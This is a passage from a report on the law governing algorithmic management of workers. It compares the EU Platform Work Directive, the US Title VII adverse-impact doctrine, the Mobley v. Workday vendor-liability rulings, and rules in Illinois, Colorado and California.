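The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive shows what stricter rules could look like. It covers people who work through digital platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, about 43 million in the EU according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Its rules apply to automated systems that make decisions about pay, access to work, promotion and account closures, and also to systems that only support those decisions.

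A platform has to tell workers which systems it uses and explain decisions to them. If it suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons. The worker can ask a person to review the decision, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Only a human may decide to close a worker's account.

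The directive also bans platforms from processing any data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. This ban is broader than the AI Act's because it covers text as well as faces and voices.

A driver with these rights would be in a stronger position than the woman in 60th place. She can ask for an explanation, but the AI Act gives her no right to a review of the decision and sets no deadline for a reply. She has a GDPR right to human intervention only if the decision counts as fully automated.

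Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and few did. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three that had adopted the necessary laws. Two days later, Stawiska (2026) reported that four of the 27 had met the deadline, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

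On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Late countries risk fines, but their workers generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until the country has passed a law implementing it. French officials were still drafting theirs, so a driver in France cannot yet use the new rights against Uber.

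### What the Quality Jobs Act might add

The Commission plans to propose rules on algorithmic management for ordinary employees as part of a Quality Jobs Act. On 7 December 2026, Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported that the Commission was due to publish the proposal on 15 December and that unions wanted it reworked.

The Commission's announced plans are fairly vague. *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) summarises the aims as making automated decisions more transparent and human-centred, and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. The package would also cover health and safety, subcontracting, changes in digital and green industries, and enforcement. In August the Commission had not decided whether to propose one directive or several laws, and Angene thought it might not propose new measures in every area.

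The European Parliament pressed for further action in its December 2025 resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, which made formal recommendations to the Commission. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess risks before and during use, and to suspend harmful systems. They would also keep employers responsible for software they buy, while making vendors accountable for its flaws. If the woman in 60th place questioned her score, neither the employer nor the vendor could then simply refer her to the other.

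Even a strong proposal would take years to give employees new rights. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws came five years later. At the same pace, a proposal made at the end of 2026 would give employees new rights at the end of 2031.

### Adverse impact in the United States

If the firm were American, the woman's main federal claim would be under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers hiring, promotion, dismissal and pay. Title VII prohibits methods that have an adverse impact on a group, even if the employer meant no harm. A case has three steps:

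- She identifies an employment practice and shows that it causes the difference between men and women.
- The firm shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
- If the firm succeeds, she can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the firm as well with less adverse impact, and that the firm refuses to adopt.

A plaintiff would normally have to identify the particular part of the process that caused the gap between groups, which is difficult with a neural network. But Title VII lets her challenge the whole process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. A firm that insists nobody can tell which inputs matter may therefore make her case easier.

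Her figures are weaker than they look. The promotion list has a z-value of 1.83, and courts usually want a value of about two or more. If the next year's list had the same rates and a court treated the two lists as independent, the value would rise to

1.83 × √2 = 2.59,

which most courts would consider significant. A defence lawyer would reply that many of the same managers appear on both lists, so the second year adds less information than this assumes.

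The final step makes the search for a less discriminatory model, described earlier, legally important. If another network predicts just as well and puts more women in the top 50, the firm will struggle to justify not using it. But Title VII prohibits employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex when choosing people for promotion. Adding points to every woman's score, as Anderson and colleagues did in their demonstration, would probably be unlawful. A firm has more freedom to change the model before it produces any scores, though lawyers disagree about how much.

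If she wins, a court can order the firm to promote her and pay the wages she lost. It cannot award punitive damages or compensation for distress unless the discrimination was intentional. That limits what a single claim is worth and makes group claims more attractive to lawyers.

The federal government has largely stopped bringing adverse-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give adverse-impact enforcement as low a priority as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then decided to close its remaining adverse-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. It had already taken down 2023 guidance that warned employers they could be liable for a tool even if a vendor designed it.

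None of this changed Title VII, which only Congress can amend. Employees can still sue after first filing a complaint with the EEOC, but they have lost an investigator that can demand an employer's records, including other people's scores.

### Whether the vendor can be sued

The leading case on vendors is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and none of them hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

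Workday argued that it supplied software and made no hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's claim to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and recommending others, and Lin held that this could make Workday liable. She contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet that only sorts applicants according to the employer's instructions. She dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

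In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40 whom Workday's system had not recommended since September 2020. The group could be very large, because Workday told the court that its customers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers control their hiring.

Both rulings decided only whether the case could continue. Neither established that the software discriminated or that Workday was in fact an agent, and other courts do not have to follow them. Mobley was an outside applicant, so the rulings also do not settle what a vendor owes to someone already employed.

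Still, the reasoning carries over easily to promotion. If the vendor's network excludes 450 managers from the panel's consideration, the vendor is performing a task that managers used to do. If the network only charts staff turnover, it resembles the spreadsheet. Under this test, a vendor cannot protect itself by writing "for information only" in the manual if the product rules people out in practice. The employer remains liable, so the woman would have two possible defendants.

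In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint with the EEOC and Colorado's civil-rights agency on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit. She had applied for promotion and had to take a video interview through HireVue. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning, rejected her, and then advised her to practise "active listening". HireVue's chief executive replied that Intuit had not used an AI assessment in the interview. An employee in this position may not find out whether a model scored her until lawyers exchange documents.

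### Rules in Illinois, Colorado and California

Some states have passed their own rules, which matter more now that federal agencies do less.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, places duties on employers that use AI in decisions about recruitment, promotion, discipline, dismissal or other terms of employment. They may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must tell employees when they use AI for these decisions. The amendment does not require audits.

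As written in 2024, Colorado's act went further. It would have required both developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It would also have let employees get reasons for an adverse decision, correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a person. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. The governor signed the act reluctantly and asked for changes, and in 2025 legislators postponed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026. Given this history, employers should check the current text and date before relying on the 2024 version.

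California regulates scores through two sets of rules. One set, issued under its discrimination law and in force since October 2025, covers any automated system that makes or "facilitates" an employment decision. It defines an employer's agents to include companies that perform functions such as screening or promotion for the employer, even through software. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. A court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how well it tested and how it responded to the results. Employers therefore have a reason to test, while under New York City's audit law they have a reason to hide a bad result.

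The other rules come from California's privacy agency. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that use automated technology to decide matters such as pay, promotion and dismissal must tell people in advance, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. These rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A panel that never opens the file of the woman in 60th place would find it hard to show that it had reviewed her result alongside other information.

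California's legislature also passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people and required written notice of many automated systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He shared the concern about misuse but considered the restrictions too broad and the notice requirements unfocused, since they would have covered even innocuous tools. He also wanted to see first how well the privacy agency's rules worked. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. As with Colorado's act, employers should check its current status.

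### Where the rules differ

| Rules | Promotion and dismissal | Vendor's position | Scores that only inform a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Both, if the system is AI | Has its own duties, but the Act gives workers no damages | Covered if the system profiles people |
| Platform Work Directive | Both, for platform workers only | The duties fall mainly on the platform | Covered |
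| Title VII | Both | Perhaps liable as an agent | Covered if they contribute to adverse impact |
| Illinois | Both | The amendment addresses employers | Probably covered, since the test is the effect |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Both | Must take reasonable care | Covered if a "substantial factor" |
| California discrimination rules | Both | Can be liable as an agent | Covered |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Both | The duties fall mainly on the employer | Not covered if a human is properly involved |

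Nearly all of these rules cover both promotion and dismissal, unlike New York City's audit law. They differ more in how they treat a score that a person considers before deciding. Under a rule that applies only when software "replaced" the decision-maker, an employer can avoid most duties by adding a real human review. Under a rule based on the score's effect, adding a reviewer who approves everything does not reduce the employer's duties. The effect test seems better suited to scoring, since most employers say that people make the final decision.

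The employer and the vendor can also divide the cost of a claim in their contract, though this does not reduce what either of them owes the person who brought it. Suppose a settlement costs $400,000 and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fee of $60,000. The employer then pays at least $340,000, whoever caused the problem. An employer that wants more protection should also negotiate for test results and access to the model, because without them it may be unable to defend the score in court.

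### Whether existing law is enough

People who think existing law suffices have a good case on discrimination. Equality law applies whether a decision comes from a neural network, a spreadsheet or a prejudiced supervisor, so nobody has to argue about what counts as AI. It requires no proof of intent, which a model does not have. An employer cannot use its failure to understand its own method as an excuse, and under *Danfoss* a lack of transparency can count against the employer. The AI Act's employment rules may fill some gaps once they apply.

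Critics reply that an employee who sees only her own score still cannot detect a pattern among 500 people. In the United States, the federal agency that used to look for such patterns has mostly stopped. In Europe, the legal duties that would lead to better records do not take effect for another year.

A more basic problem is that discrimination law, even if better enforced, does not cover errors that affect all groups equally. Suppose the woman is in 60th place only because the firm counted two retirements as resignations, and that this mistake affects men and women equally. Discrimination law does not help her, because nobody has treated her worse for being a woman. In Europe she can use the GDPR to have the figure corrected, but she has no general right to the promotion she would have won. In most American states a private employer may pass her over or dismiss her because of an incorrect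 figure.

If a score contributes to a dismissal, the law could require the employer to show the employee the inputs beforehand, correct factual errors and decide again. Platform workers already have similar rights in countries that have passed the necessary laws. Such a rule would be easier to defend than one that made every mistaken appraisal unlawful, which would be unworkable. Employers have always been free to make bad decisions about promotion.
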